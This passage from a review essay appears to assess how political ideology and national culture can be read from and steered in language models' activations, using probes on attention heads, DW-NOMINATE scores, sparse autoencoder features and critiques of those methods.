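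A large model may also keep perspectives apart if its input indicates which one applies. In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, Underwood proposed training models to associate each text with its date, publication or nationality, so that one model could represent many points of view. To test how far existing models already do this, researchers could run American and British passages about cotton from 1890 to 1910 through an open-weight model, record the activations for "cotton" and project them onto an affluence axis. They could then compare the results with the separate embeddings of that period. If the American association with wealth reappeared, the model would have preserved at least that difference.

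### The case for studying the aggregate

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) are more optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. They agree that language models lose much of the variation among individuals, but argue that large cultural trends do too. In one experiment they cite, preferences shared by less than 20% of a population were enough to lead large, separate groups to invent similar categories for unfamiliar things. If communication amplifies weak common tendencies in this way, a model that has learned mainly those tendencies may predict the outcome well enough.

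One study used GPT-3, trained on text from before COVID, to predict the attitudes and arguments of Republicans and Democrats on vaccine mandates. Researchers have also reported that scientific papers that independently make the same breakthrough can be identified by their similar positions in an embedding of citations. In both cases, the surrounding culture seems to limit which ideas people are likely to have next.

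Waller and Anderson applied the method of *The Geometry of Culture* to data on which Reddit communities people took part in, rather than the words they wrote. Two communities are close together if the same users participate in both, and an axis can run, for example, from a left-wing community to a right-wing one. Of all the work with these axes, this comes closest to digital methods because it uses traces that users left on a platform.

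The vaccine study is weaker evidence for the geometric approach, because the researchers had GPT-3 imitate partisans and studied what it wrote. American party identity is also an unusually easy test. Guilbeault and colleagues expect models to do worse with looser identities, such as birdwatchers or people who prefer coffee to tea.

More importantly, their argument supports averaging across individuals better than it supports averaging across groups. The people in the experiment communicated with one another, so their categories converged. A foundation model's training text combines writing from groups that may never have had contact, so its average may not match a trend in any of them. The argument is therefore a good reason to ignore the differences between two Democrats in a study of American politics, but not the differences between two countries in a study of marriage.

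### When the instrument changes the culture

Guilbeault and colleagues also warn that models now influence the cultures they measure. They describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture, a distinction they borrow from sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on finance. For example, a pollster who finds a new cluster of opinions can advise campaigns on how to appeal to the voters who hold them. If the messages work, those voters change their minds and the poll is out of date. With language models, the same technology both measures culture and acts on it. Within about a year of its introduction, the transformer design had led to both BERT, which analyzes text, and the first GPT, which writes it.

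The authors "playfully" call this an uncertainty principle for generative AI. They claim that the more precisely models determine a culture's position, the less reliably anyone can predict where it will go next. The name refers to Werner Heisenberg's principle in quantum physics:

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Δx is the spread in a particle's position, Δp is the spread in its momentum, and ħ is a constant of nature. If one spread shrinks far enough, the other must grow, no matter how careful the physicist is. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge that their version is not a fundamental fact about the physical world. They see it as the latest case of people using knowledge to gain control. They offer no comparable formula and do not measure the trade-off.

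The analogy adds little beyond a memorable name, and it wrongly emphasizes precision. A model's effect on a culture depends on how many people use it and for what. A crude chatbot with a billion users could have a larger effect than an excellent map of voters' opinions that nobody uses.

A model's influence on a culture doesn't necessarily make that culture harder to predict. The evidence offered for the opposite view is research showing that AI makes writing and science more uniform, and that models trained on generated text become less faithful to the original. But if everyone's prose becomes more alike, next year's prose should be easier to predict. The research does show that models can change culture, which is a serious point by itself. Törnberg and Uitermark made a similar point, without using physics, when they argued that people act on what they learn about society.

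Researchers could test the stronger claim by using the same embedding method to forecast word associations in online communities that rely heavily on AI writing tools and in communities that hardly use them. They would need equally accurate starting measurements of both. If the forecasts failed sooner in the communities that rely on AI, AI use would be a plausible cause. To test the role of precision, researchers would also have to vary the accuracy of the starting measurements.

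Feedback between models and their training data already complicates research on new models. *LLMs and the Embedding of All the World* (Brunila, 2025) describes how people's use of systems built on embeddings produces data for further embeddings. An affluence axis in a recent model may therefore reflect partly how people write about money and partly how earlier chatbots did. Comparing it with the same axis in a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would help separate the two, but not fully, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it.

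## Political viewpoints in a model's activations

An axis built from word pairs depends on which words the researcher picks. Political researchers can instead start from an existing scale and search a model's activations for a direction that matches it. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) did this in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, using a scale that political scientists derive from votes in the US Congress.

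### A scale made from votes

The scale is called DW-NOMINATE. Nourji (2026) explains it in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a Brown University thesis that repeats and extends the study by Kim and colleagues. The method gives each member of Congress a position and adjusts the positions until they fit the members' votes on each bill as well as possible, so members who vote alike end up close together. The first dimension runs from −1 to 1, which political scientists interpret as liberal to conservative. A second dimension captures other divisions, such as regional or racial ones, but neither study uses it.

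The method does not use the content of the bills or members' reasons for their votes. A far-left member who votes with the Republicans because she rejects her own party's compromises can therefore get a more moderate score than her speeches would suggest.

### From a name to a score

Kim and colleagues used the scores of the president and members of the 2019 to 2021 Congress, 552 politicians in total. For each politician, they asked a model to generate a statement by that person and supplied "In 2019, [name] said that" as the start of the answer. They recorded the activations at the end of this text, before the model had written anything. The prompt did not mention a party.

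They took the activations from attention heads, which are the parallel attention calculations within each layer. Their three models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, were all chat versions with 32 layers of 32 heads. That makes 1,024 heads, each of which produces 128 numbers per token. For every head they fitted a separate linear probe, which predicts a politician's score as a weighted sum of those numbers:

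ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈

Here *x* stands for the head's activations, θ for the weights and ŷ for the predicted score. Suppose a head had only three numbers, (2, 1, 0), and the weights were 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. The prediction would be 0.6 − 0.1 + 0, or 0.5. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that minimize

loss = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₁₂₈²)

The first term sums the squared errors over all politicians in the training data. The second penalizes large weights, because 128 unconstrained weights could easily fit noise in the data. The fitted weights also define a direction in the head's activation space, and moving along it raises the predicted score toward the conservative end.

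Kim and colleagues trained each probe on half of the politicians, used it to predict the scores of the other half, and then swapped the halves and repeated the process. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Rank correlation | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
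|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average prediction of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best head after shuffling the scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Lawmakers' probes applied to news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

### What else a probe might be picking up

Among 1,024 heads, some will do well by luck. To test for this, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians and refitted the probes. The best heads then reached only about 0.15, so luck explains little of the result. The non-linear probes, which can learn curved relationships, did hardly better than the linear ones, which supports the claim that the scale lies along a straight line in the activations.

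Another check is weaker than it looks. To see whether a probe could fit any systematic label, the researchers replaced each score *y* with sin(10*y*), which scrambles the order of the scale. The best heads still reached about 0.55. Party alone might explain this, since the new scores can still separate Democrats from Republicans. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 gets a new score of 0.76, and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96.

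Party membership could also explain much of the main result. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale. A prediction that gave every Democrat one value and every Republican another would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true scores, about as high as the best results in the table. A real probe gives everyone a slightly different value, so one that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would score 0.75. The results are above that, which suggests that the probes also capture some differences within parties. Separate correlations for Democrats and Republicans would test this more directly, but Kim and colleagues did not report them.

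Nourji tested how much of what the probes detect comes from the politician's name alone. He asked models to spell politicians' names backwards, a task unrelated to politics, and fitted probes to the activations. The best heads reached 0.77 in Llama 2, 0.68 in Llama 3.1 and 0.69 in Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.85, 0.88 and 0.83 for the political prompt. Much of what the probes detect is therefore already present when the model processes a familiar name, even if the prompt doesn't ask it to imagine what that person would say.

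To test whether the probes had learned anything beyond politicians, Kim and colleagues prompted the models with the names of 400 news outlets and applied the existing probes without refitting them. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels judge individual articles. The correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 are good evidence that the probes hadn't just memorized lawmakers' scores. But outlets such as Fox News also have partisan reputations, so the models may again have relied on what people write about a name.

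Kim and colleagues also ran the probes on essays that the models wrote about issues such as immigration, with no politician or outlet in the prompt. The predictions changed sensibly from phrase to phrase. A passage on the benefits of immigration scored as liberal, and one that called abortion the intentional termination of a human life scored as conservative. These are selected examples, and the average scores are harder to interpret. The average across 90 essays per model was slightly conservative, although raters found other texts by the same models, written without steering, to be liberal on average. Differences in the prompts could explain this, but a researcher should not assume that zero on the probe's scale is the political center.

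### Information that is present and information the model uses

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that someone can extract the information. Suppose one head tracks which state a politician represents, so that the model can write "the senator from Vermont". Because states differ politically, a probe on that head could predict DW-NOMINATE scores fairly well, even if the head had no effect on the political arguments the model writes. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a guide for psychologists, makes the corresponding distinction between probing a model and intervening in it.

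Kim and colleagues steered the models along the selected heads' directions, with a strength α between −30 and 30, while the models wrote short statements on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the resulting 1,134 texts, after the researchers had checked its ratings of 21 texts against those of ten people with varied politics. Text tended to be more conservative at higher α, with correlations of 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion. The steered text was not always consistent. At a strength of 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

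Steering also worked on events too recent for Llama 2's training data. Given neutral facts about a 2024 law on nuclear energy, the model produced arguments for the law under both liberal and conservative steering. The liberal arguments stressed environmental benefits, and the conservative ones stressed limits on fuel from Russia and China. Llama 2 could not have memorized either party's position on that law, so the direction must affect the arguments it produces about new material.

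In Llama 2, heads in both the earlier and the later layers predicted lawmakers' scores. Steering the heads in layers 1 to 21 changed the slant of the text, with a correlation of 0.54, but steering those in layers 22 to 32 had no detectable effect (−0.02). One possible reason is that too few layers remained after them to turn the change into different arguments. Choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy alone could therefore lead to heads that don't affect the text. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate head in Llama 3.1 8B was in layer 30 of 32.

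Steering that works on one task may not work on another. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered models with directions found by the same method and asked them to judge whether statements were liberal or conservative. Pushing Llama 2 to the left made it call more statements conservative, as if it were judging them from further left. In Llama 3.1, the effect was mostly the opposite, and its correlation with steering strength varied from −0.55 to 0.94 depending on how many heads Zhang changed. Simulated votes were even harder to steer. When a model was asked to vote as a liberal, it nearly always chose Biden over Trump, regardless of steering. When Llama 2 was asked to vote as a conservative, pushing it to the right made it choose Biden more often. Zhang suggests that votes may depend on other directions, or that post-training may have made the models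 resistant to steering on this subject.

### Reading the party behind a tweet

The studies described so far started from famous names. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026), a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, started from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, the kind of user data that digital methods have long relied on. When she asked Llama 3.1 8B for the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. She then trained a probe on the model's activations after layer 18. On tweets held out of training, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

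Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. She is probably right, but these two percentages measure different things. The average scores of the two parties' tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a single cutoff would sort about 83% of the tweets correctly. The gap between the probe and the model's answers would then be about 19 percentage points rather than 29. The probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples. The classifier in Gekhman and colleagues' study of factual knowledge had the same advantage.

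Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 political phrases. When steered to the left, it wrote that Medicare for All would be a more equitable way to provide health care. When steered to the right, it called the plan a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, in a quotation that Tam could not trace. The direction is evidently associated with people and organizations as well as opinions. Some results were the opposite of what Tam steered for. For example, steering to the right produced an argument that adding seats to the Supreme Court would be constitutional.

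Tam also tried removing the direction altogether. The model then wrote a bland biography of Bernie Sanders, but it described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", which suggests that not all of its partisanship lay along that direction. Tam therefore says that removal weakens partisan content but doesn't guarantee neutrality. This is more accurate than her abstract, where she calls partisan bias a feature that researchers can precisely locate and steer.

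Studying only assistants that sound balanced doesn't avoid the problem. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) applies the layer-18 direction to 84 prompts, on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak, and argues that the training which makes a model's answers look neutral leaves its partisan structure intact.

### Strict fathers and nurturing parents

Political text also differs in how it frames an issue. The linguist George Lakoff argues that people think of the nation as a family. Those who favor a "strict father" want authorities to impose discipline, while those who favor a "nurturing parent" want authorities to care for people and help them develop. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) looked for these two frames inside a model.

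They first had five models write texts meant to evoke ten frames, arranged in five opposing pairs. Besides the two family frames, the frames included "us vs. them" and opposing views of nature and of how information spreads. Annotators judged that about 90% of GPT-4's texts evoked the intended frame, compared with 78% for Mistral 7B, 72% for Llama 2 7B, 65% for Yi 6B and 55% for Vicuna 7B.

Asghari and Nenno used causal tracing to locate the family frames in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model a sentence about how misbehavior is met in the "strict father" frame, which it correctly completed with "punishment". They then replaced the frame's name with random noise, which ruined the answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time. The answer came back when they restored the activations at either the end of the frame's name in the early layers or the last word of the prompt in the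 later ones. They chose layer 17, near the start of those later layers, for a probe on whole stories. The probe used only one of the 4,096 numbers at the last token and distinguished strict-father stories from others with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. For nurturing-parent stories, it used a different number and scored 0.88.

Each group had only about 39 texts, a fifth of them for testing, so a single story could change these scores noticeably. The comparison stories were about other frames, such as humanity's mastery of nature, and may not have involved families at all, while every strict-father story contained the word "father". Asghari and Nenno acknowledge that the probe may have detected simpler things, such as punishment or care.

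The two experiments also support each other less than they seem to. Causal tracing is an intervention, so it shows that the model uses the restored activations, but only to complete a sentence that names the frame. The probe concerns stories that evoke a frame without naming it, and the researchers did not change the model's activations while it processed them. Lakoff's theory is about politics, so a better test would use texts that aren't about families, such as speeches for and against long prison sentences. If the probe sorted those correctly, and steering along its direction changed the model's arguments about prisons, that would be good evidence for the frame. For now, the study shows that Llama 3 can connect the names of the frames with suitable ideas, and that its activations distinguish two small sets of stories from others.

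### What the direction stands for

The DW-NOMINATE direction has better support than the frames, but what it represents is still unclear. The training text probably includes some DW-NOMINATE scores, but far more of it must be news, speeches and arguments about politicians. The direction may therefore track politicians' reputations, which usually match their votes. Researchers could test this on politicians whose reputations and votes differ, such as a left-wing rebel with a moderate DW-NOMINATE score.

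*Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind, though from a model's outputs rather than its activations. The model generally placed members of the Green bloc further left than their votes did, and Social Democrats further right. It was also worse at capturing differences among Social Democrats than differences within other blocs. A model that relied on party reputations would make such errors.

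In a 2026 master's thesis, Zhang extends the method to images, including official portraits of members of Congress, and reports that a direction found with text also tracks political cues in pictures. He offers a more ambitious interpretation, arguing that the models bind a politician's name, party, ideology and appearance in one shared dimension. But the model may instead use each cue to guess a party, and the direction may mostly encode that guess. Comparing moderate and radical members of the same party would also help test this.

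A viewpoint may also involve more than a position on a left-right scale. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) had models adopt a liberal or a conservative viewpoint and compared how they represented 10,000 common English words. Consistent differences between the two appeared in the second half of the layers. If a conservative viewpoint changes how a model relates "freedom" to "tax" and "church", a single left-right score will miss much of that viewpoint. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can conflate distinct political concepts, so they look for several dimensions instead.

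### Parties and parliaments outside the United States

Kim and colleagues tried their American probes on 411 parties from other countries. They prompted Llama 2 with a statement by a lawmaker from each party and compared the predictions with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which codes parties' election programs. The correlation was 0.53 overall, but 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 in Canada and 0.85 in the United Kingdom. In some other countries it was negative, so the probes tended to put the parties in the wrong order. The probes work best in English-speaking democracies and are not a universal measure of left and right.

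The American probes might have failed abroad even if the model represented foreign politics well along another direction. Nourji therefore fitted new probes to the votes of 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. The best heads reached 0.42 in Llama 2, 0.46 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.67 in Llama 3.1. These figures are low, since a probe that put each member in the correct half of the scale and guessed the order within each half would get 0.75. Probes for the US Congresses of the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data is not the main reason. The models may have seen too little text about most of these politicians, or much of that text may have been in languages they handle less well. The American left–right scale may also be a poor match for Europe's.

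Nourji also found that the heads that best predicted American scores were largely the ones that best predicted European scores. The two rankings of heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, well above the 0.48 to 0.62 for comparisons with spelling names backwards. He interprets this as a partly shared structure for politics. But each head produces 128 numbers, and the American and European probes could weight them quite differently, so the same heads need not contain the same direction. Applying the American probes directly to the European politicians would test whether the direction is shared.

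Rank correlations also don't measure how far apart two parties are. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) found that seven models were better at comparing parties in Japan and South Korea than at rating them individually. When asked which of four parties emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always choosing the lowest level. The study covers model outputs and issue emphasis, not activations or left–right positions. Still, a probe with a high rank correlation could have the same weakness, so a researcher who wants distances should check the predicted values as well as their order.

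Many party systems also need more than one axis. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain on two scales, one economic and one running from green and libertarian values to traditional and nationalist ones. A party that wants generous pensions and little immigration would be left-wing on the first scale and traditional on the second, but a probe trained on Congress would have to give it a single score.

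The language of the prompt can change a model's apparent political position. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), five models answered the Political Compass questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All of them stayed on the economic left in every language, but their positions shifted, some much more than others. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) covers more languages, with average scores from −2.2 in Persian, on the left, to 1.2 in Northern Sotho, on the right. Each average is based on 62 statements, and for many languages the margin of error includes zero. Researchers could test whether language changes the model's internal scale or only its answers by translating the same statements, recording the activations in each language and checking whether one direction orders them all correctly.

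## Features that track national cultures, and how far features can be trusted

Researchers can compare a political direction in a model with votes or party ratings. National culture has no such scale, so two teams in 2026 used country names as labels and searched for features that were more active for one country than for others. Both took their features from ready-made sparse autoencoders.

### Two scores for a cultural feature

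Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that represent what a model knows about a culture, rather than words such as "Chinese". They used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1,500 questions for each of 14 cultures (12 countries, plus Assam and Northern Nigeria). The questions came from two international surveys of values and attitudes, and from two collections about manners and everyday life.

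They gave each feature two scores for each culture:

specificity = average activity for this culture − average activity for the other cultures

injection = average activity for this culture − average activity on the same questions with no culture named

Suppose a feature's activity averages 9 on questions about China, 1 on questions about other cultures and 1.5 on questions that name no culture. Its two scores for China are 9 − 1 = 8 and 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. A feature for sports in general might average 6 on all three kinds of question, so both its scores would be 0.

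The second score controls for the topic of the question but not for the country's name, so a feature that merely detected the word "China" would do very well on both scores. Zou and colleagues therefore reworded each question in five ways and also turned it into a sentence with a blank to fill. They compared a culture's top five features in the two formats by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across the two lists. In the last layers this overlap was about 25%, or two shared features out of eight. Between different cultures it was below 10%.

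However, the reworded questions still name the country. "What is the most famous traditional sport in China?" becomes "The most famous traditional sport in China is", and a detector for the word "China" would be active on both. The test therefore shows that the features do not depend on one sentence pattern, but it cannot show that they represent anything beyond the country's name.

### Removing and adding the features

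Zou and colleagues then removed the features' directions while the models answered multiple-choice questions about the cultures. For a direction *d* of length 1, the new activations are:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

If *x* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), removing the component of *x* along *d* leaves (0, 4). Removing ten features at layer 23 of Gemma reduced accuracy from about 57% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing ten random features made little difference.

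Gemma's answers evidently depend on something in those ten directions, but it may not be culture. Removing random features is an easy baseline to beat, because most features are inactive on any given text. The team removed the most active features, some of which might help with any multiple-choice question, and did not report accuracy on questions unrelated to culture. They could also have tested whether removing the features for Greece changed the answers about Iran.

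To steer the model, they averaged the directions of a culture's features, doubled that average, subtracted the average direction of features that might cause confusion, and added the resulting vector to the activations at one layer. They needed only 50 labelled examples per culture to choose the features. The table shows the average of their published scores for eight cultures.

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
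|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.3% | 53.4% |
| Prompt designed to bring out cultural knowledge | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| Steering without a sparse autoencoder | 61.6% | 56.4% |
| Steering with features | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| Steering with features and the prompt | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Zou and colleagues report averages on Llama of 66% for feature steering and 63% for prompting, but their scores for the eight cultures do not support that gap. Feature steering did beat the simpler kind of steering in both models. On Llama, prompting lowered accuracy from 60% to 57% for Assam and from 59% to 56% for Northern Nigeria, while feature steering raised both to 62%.

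The Llama result may still depend more on country names than on customs. Zou and colleagues steered that model at layer 4 of 32, where removing features had done the most damage. Early layers mostly encode word forms, so the features there may well be detectors for those names.

### Recognizing a country without its name

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used a language model to delete country names, nationalities and places from short statements about customs in 22 countries. A sentence about maple syrup in Canada, for instance, became one about maple syrup. They then trained a linear probe to identify each statement's country from Gemma 2 9B's activations.

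The probe's best F1 score was 53.2, compared with 4.5 for chance. F1 combines precision and recall. If the probe labels 50 statements Greek and 30 of them are, its precision is 0.6. If the test contains 60 Greek statements, the probe has found half of them, so its recall is 0.5. F1 is twice the product of the two rates divided by their sum, here 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55 on a scale to 100. Khanuja and colleagues averaged F1 over all the countries. A perfect score was impossible because many statements, such as one about the popularity of tea, fit several countries. The labels also overlap, with England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate answers.

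This is much better evidence than the reworded questions gave that Gemma's activations distinguish countries by more than their names. Single words could still account for a good part of the score, since a word like "gelato" suggests Italy. F1 was above 30 in every layer, including the earliest, where the model has hardly begun to combine words. Khanuja and colleagues did not report results for a classifier that only counts words, which would show how much of the score depends on using a language model.

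### From features to cultural embeddings

The probe used ordinary activations. To find which features distinguish the countries, the team built "cultural embeddings" from 4,334 statements. About half came from CANDLE, a collection of sentences about cultures taken from the web. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to describe lesser-known customs without identifying the country.

For each statement, the researchers recorded every feature's highest activity on any token. They then computed how much a feature's activity *A* reveals about the country *C*, a quantity called mutual information:

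I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c))]

The sum runs over all combinations of activity level and country. If Turkey and Mexico have equally many statements, an on/off feature that is on for every Turkish statement and no Mexican one provides 1 bit of information, which is enough to identify the country. A feature that is on for three quarters of the Turkish statements and one quarter of the Mexican ones provides about 0.19 bits, and one that is on equally often for both provides none.

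Khanuja and colleagues kept the most informative features and averaged each one's activity over each country's statements. The resulting list of numbers is the country's cultural embedding. Unlike in a word embedding, each number belongs to a feature that someone can look up.

Every CANDLE sentence contained the country's name or a variant of it, which strongly affected which features were selected. When the team used only those sentences with the smaller Gemma 2 2B, 14% of the selected features came from the first layer. Adding GPT-4.1's statements reduced the share to 0.2%, but roughly half of the combined collection still contained names. The 53.2 result therefore shows that activations can identify a country without its name, but the features in the embeddings have not been shown to do so.

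### Olives, tea and sanctions

Some of the selected features make good sense. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared one that Neuronpedia labels as olives and olive oil production. A tea feature was active for 18 of the 22 countries, most of all for England, China and Turkey.

Other features mostly reflect how people write about a country. Two of Russia's most distinctive features concerned sanctions and international relations, whereas France and Italy had features for food. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the training data present Russia mainly through geopolitics. They listed one feature about Islam as unique to both Egypt and Turkey, so "unique" evidently means only that the feature stood out for each country. Some labels are clearly doubtful, since one early-layer feature for Thailand is labelled as African countries and geography, and Australia has one labelled as India.

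The team also used the embeddings to see where Gemma's writing is set by default. They gave it creative tasks, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and compared the features active on each text with the embeddings. When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of the texts were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. This probably reflects a real bias, but the method, like comparisons with national surveys, always yields a nearest country. The prompts were also in English, and plain English text may resemble the British and American embeddings even when nothing in the story is British or American.

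### Steering stories toward a country

To steer Gemma toward a country, Khanuja and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of the other countries from that country's embedding. They multiplied each feature's direction by the difference for that feature, summed the results and added a multiple of the sum to the activations at every layer. Two language models then judged the stories. If they disagreed about which of two stories was better, the comparison counted as a tie.

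Against texts from a prompt that began with "I am from" and the country's name, the steered texts won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. On the rarity of the cultural details, they won 53% and lost 17%. Results varied a lot by country. For Thailand, steering won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3, but for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named the country, the results for Egypt improved to 13 wins and 5 losses.

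The comparison behind these figures favored steering in two ways. First, the team tuned the steering strength but not the competing prompt. For each country, they picked the lowest strength at which the steered texts scored better than the prompted ones, and they do not describe a separate set of prompts for making this choice. Second, the competing prompt did not ask for unusual local details, although any user who wanted them could easily do so.

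Another problem is that the judges may favor stereotypes. Asked to review an imaginary gadget, Gemma with the Indian prompt alone invented a machine for brewing chai, which the judges gave 7 out of 10 for faithfulness. With steering added, it invented a divine flute from the house of Krishna, which scored 8. In the Egyptian kite story, the prompt alone produced a boy named Youssef with a kite named after starry nights, which scored 5. Adding steering produced a narrator named Ka-Ra whose kite showed hieroglyphs and the god Horus. This version scored 6, although modern Egyptians might reasonably consider Youssef more like themselves.

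### What a country label leaves out

Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that using countries as a stand-in for culture hides cultural differences within each country. They say their method would work with any labels, such as regions or communities. Finer labels would help, since a wedding in Chennai and one in a Punjabi village have the same label in this study.

They would not fix a bias in how the method selects features. Selecting by mutual information favors features that distinguish one group from the others and discards those that groups share. Most of a day in Bangkok consists of things people also do in Athens, such as taking children to school and worrying about rent, and none of this can enter the Thai embedding. The embedding is closer to a tourist's list of differences than to a description of a way of life, and steering with it exaggerates those differences.

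In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), a large group of humanities scholars and computer scientists, object to treating culture as a variable to be measured. They describe culture as "a dynamic, contested space where social meaning is made". They argue that meaning depends on the situation in which someone makes or reads a thing, that several interpretations can be valid at once, and that interpretations conflict, often productively, so a method that settles on one loses something.

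This objection is serious for a custom such as arranged marriage. In India, parents, daughters, reformers and priests disagree about what the custom is for and whether it should continue, and this disagreement is part of the culture. A country label treats the custom as a property of India, and an average over statements about India cannot represent the disagreement, however good the features are.

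The measurements still have value despite this objection. Gemma's association of Russia with sanctions is a finding about the model, whatever culture turns out to be. Researchers could also study disagreement more directly by recording a model's activations for the same custom as a mother, a daughter and a priest might describe it, then checking whether the model distinguishes the three views. Kommers and colleagues want evaluations to include people as well as machines. In this case, people from the community would have to judge whether the three descriptions are fair.

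### Testing the features on Llama

All of this assumes that a feature's label roughly describes what the feature represents. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, the family of dictionaries that both cultural studies used for Llama. The three philosophers tried to repeat the main results of Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

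They confirmed the basic results. In layer 18 they found a feature for coffee that was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences, which ranged from physics to cappuccino. When they strengthened it, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Strengthening more abstract features also changed the output. For example, a feature for regret turned a cheerful opening about summer into a sad one.

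Other features did not fit their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, Llama's account of a funeral used "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". A feature labelled as discussions of climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens.

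One feature was labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, but it was also active on "morsel" and "morals". A cultural researcher who compared its average activity on texts about Morocco and texts about other countries could miss this. The feature would probably get a high specificity score anyway, because "Morocco" is much more common in the first group.

The labels also did not reliably distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, with labels that stressed cafés, drinks or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, but the features were not consistently most active on the terms chosen for their own labels. Someone looking for the cultural side of coffee could not have picked the right feature by its label.

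The effect of steering depended on its strength. At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the sport Llama named as its favorite from baseball to soccer. It produced tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8. Strengthening a feature for pigeons made Llama name the American robin as an example of a bird.

Ronge and colleagues selected these examples, so their work does not show how common such failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use features for AI safety. But a cultural researcher can tolerate some bad features as long as she identifies them. It is also often unclear whether the feature or the label is wrong. A language model wrote the labels from examples, and "the letters *coff*" would have accurately described a consistent feature.

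### Another dictionary from the same model

Even a correctly labeled feature may not appear again if the sparse autoencoder is retrained. Training starts from random numbers, which are determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

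To decide whether features from two dictionaries are the same, researchers compare their directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, counts a feature as paired if its cosine with some feature in the other dictionary is above 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is very close in a space with thousands of dimensions, though it would be lenient in two.

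Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary widely. This is unfortunate for the study of culture, because the customs of small communities are the kind of thing rare features would represent.

The instability may affect individual features more than the information they carry together. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a second dictionary can cover the same region of a model's latent space with different directions, so individual features may not match even when both dictionaries cover the same region. Khanuja and colleagues' embeddings, which combine many features, may therefore be more reproducible than a claim about the olive feature alone. They could test this by rebuilding the embeddings from dictionaries trained with other seeds.

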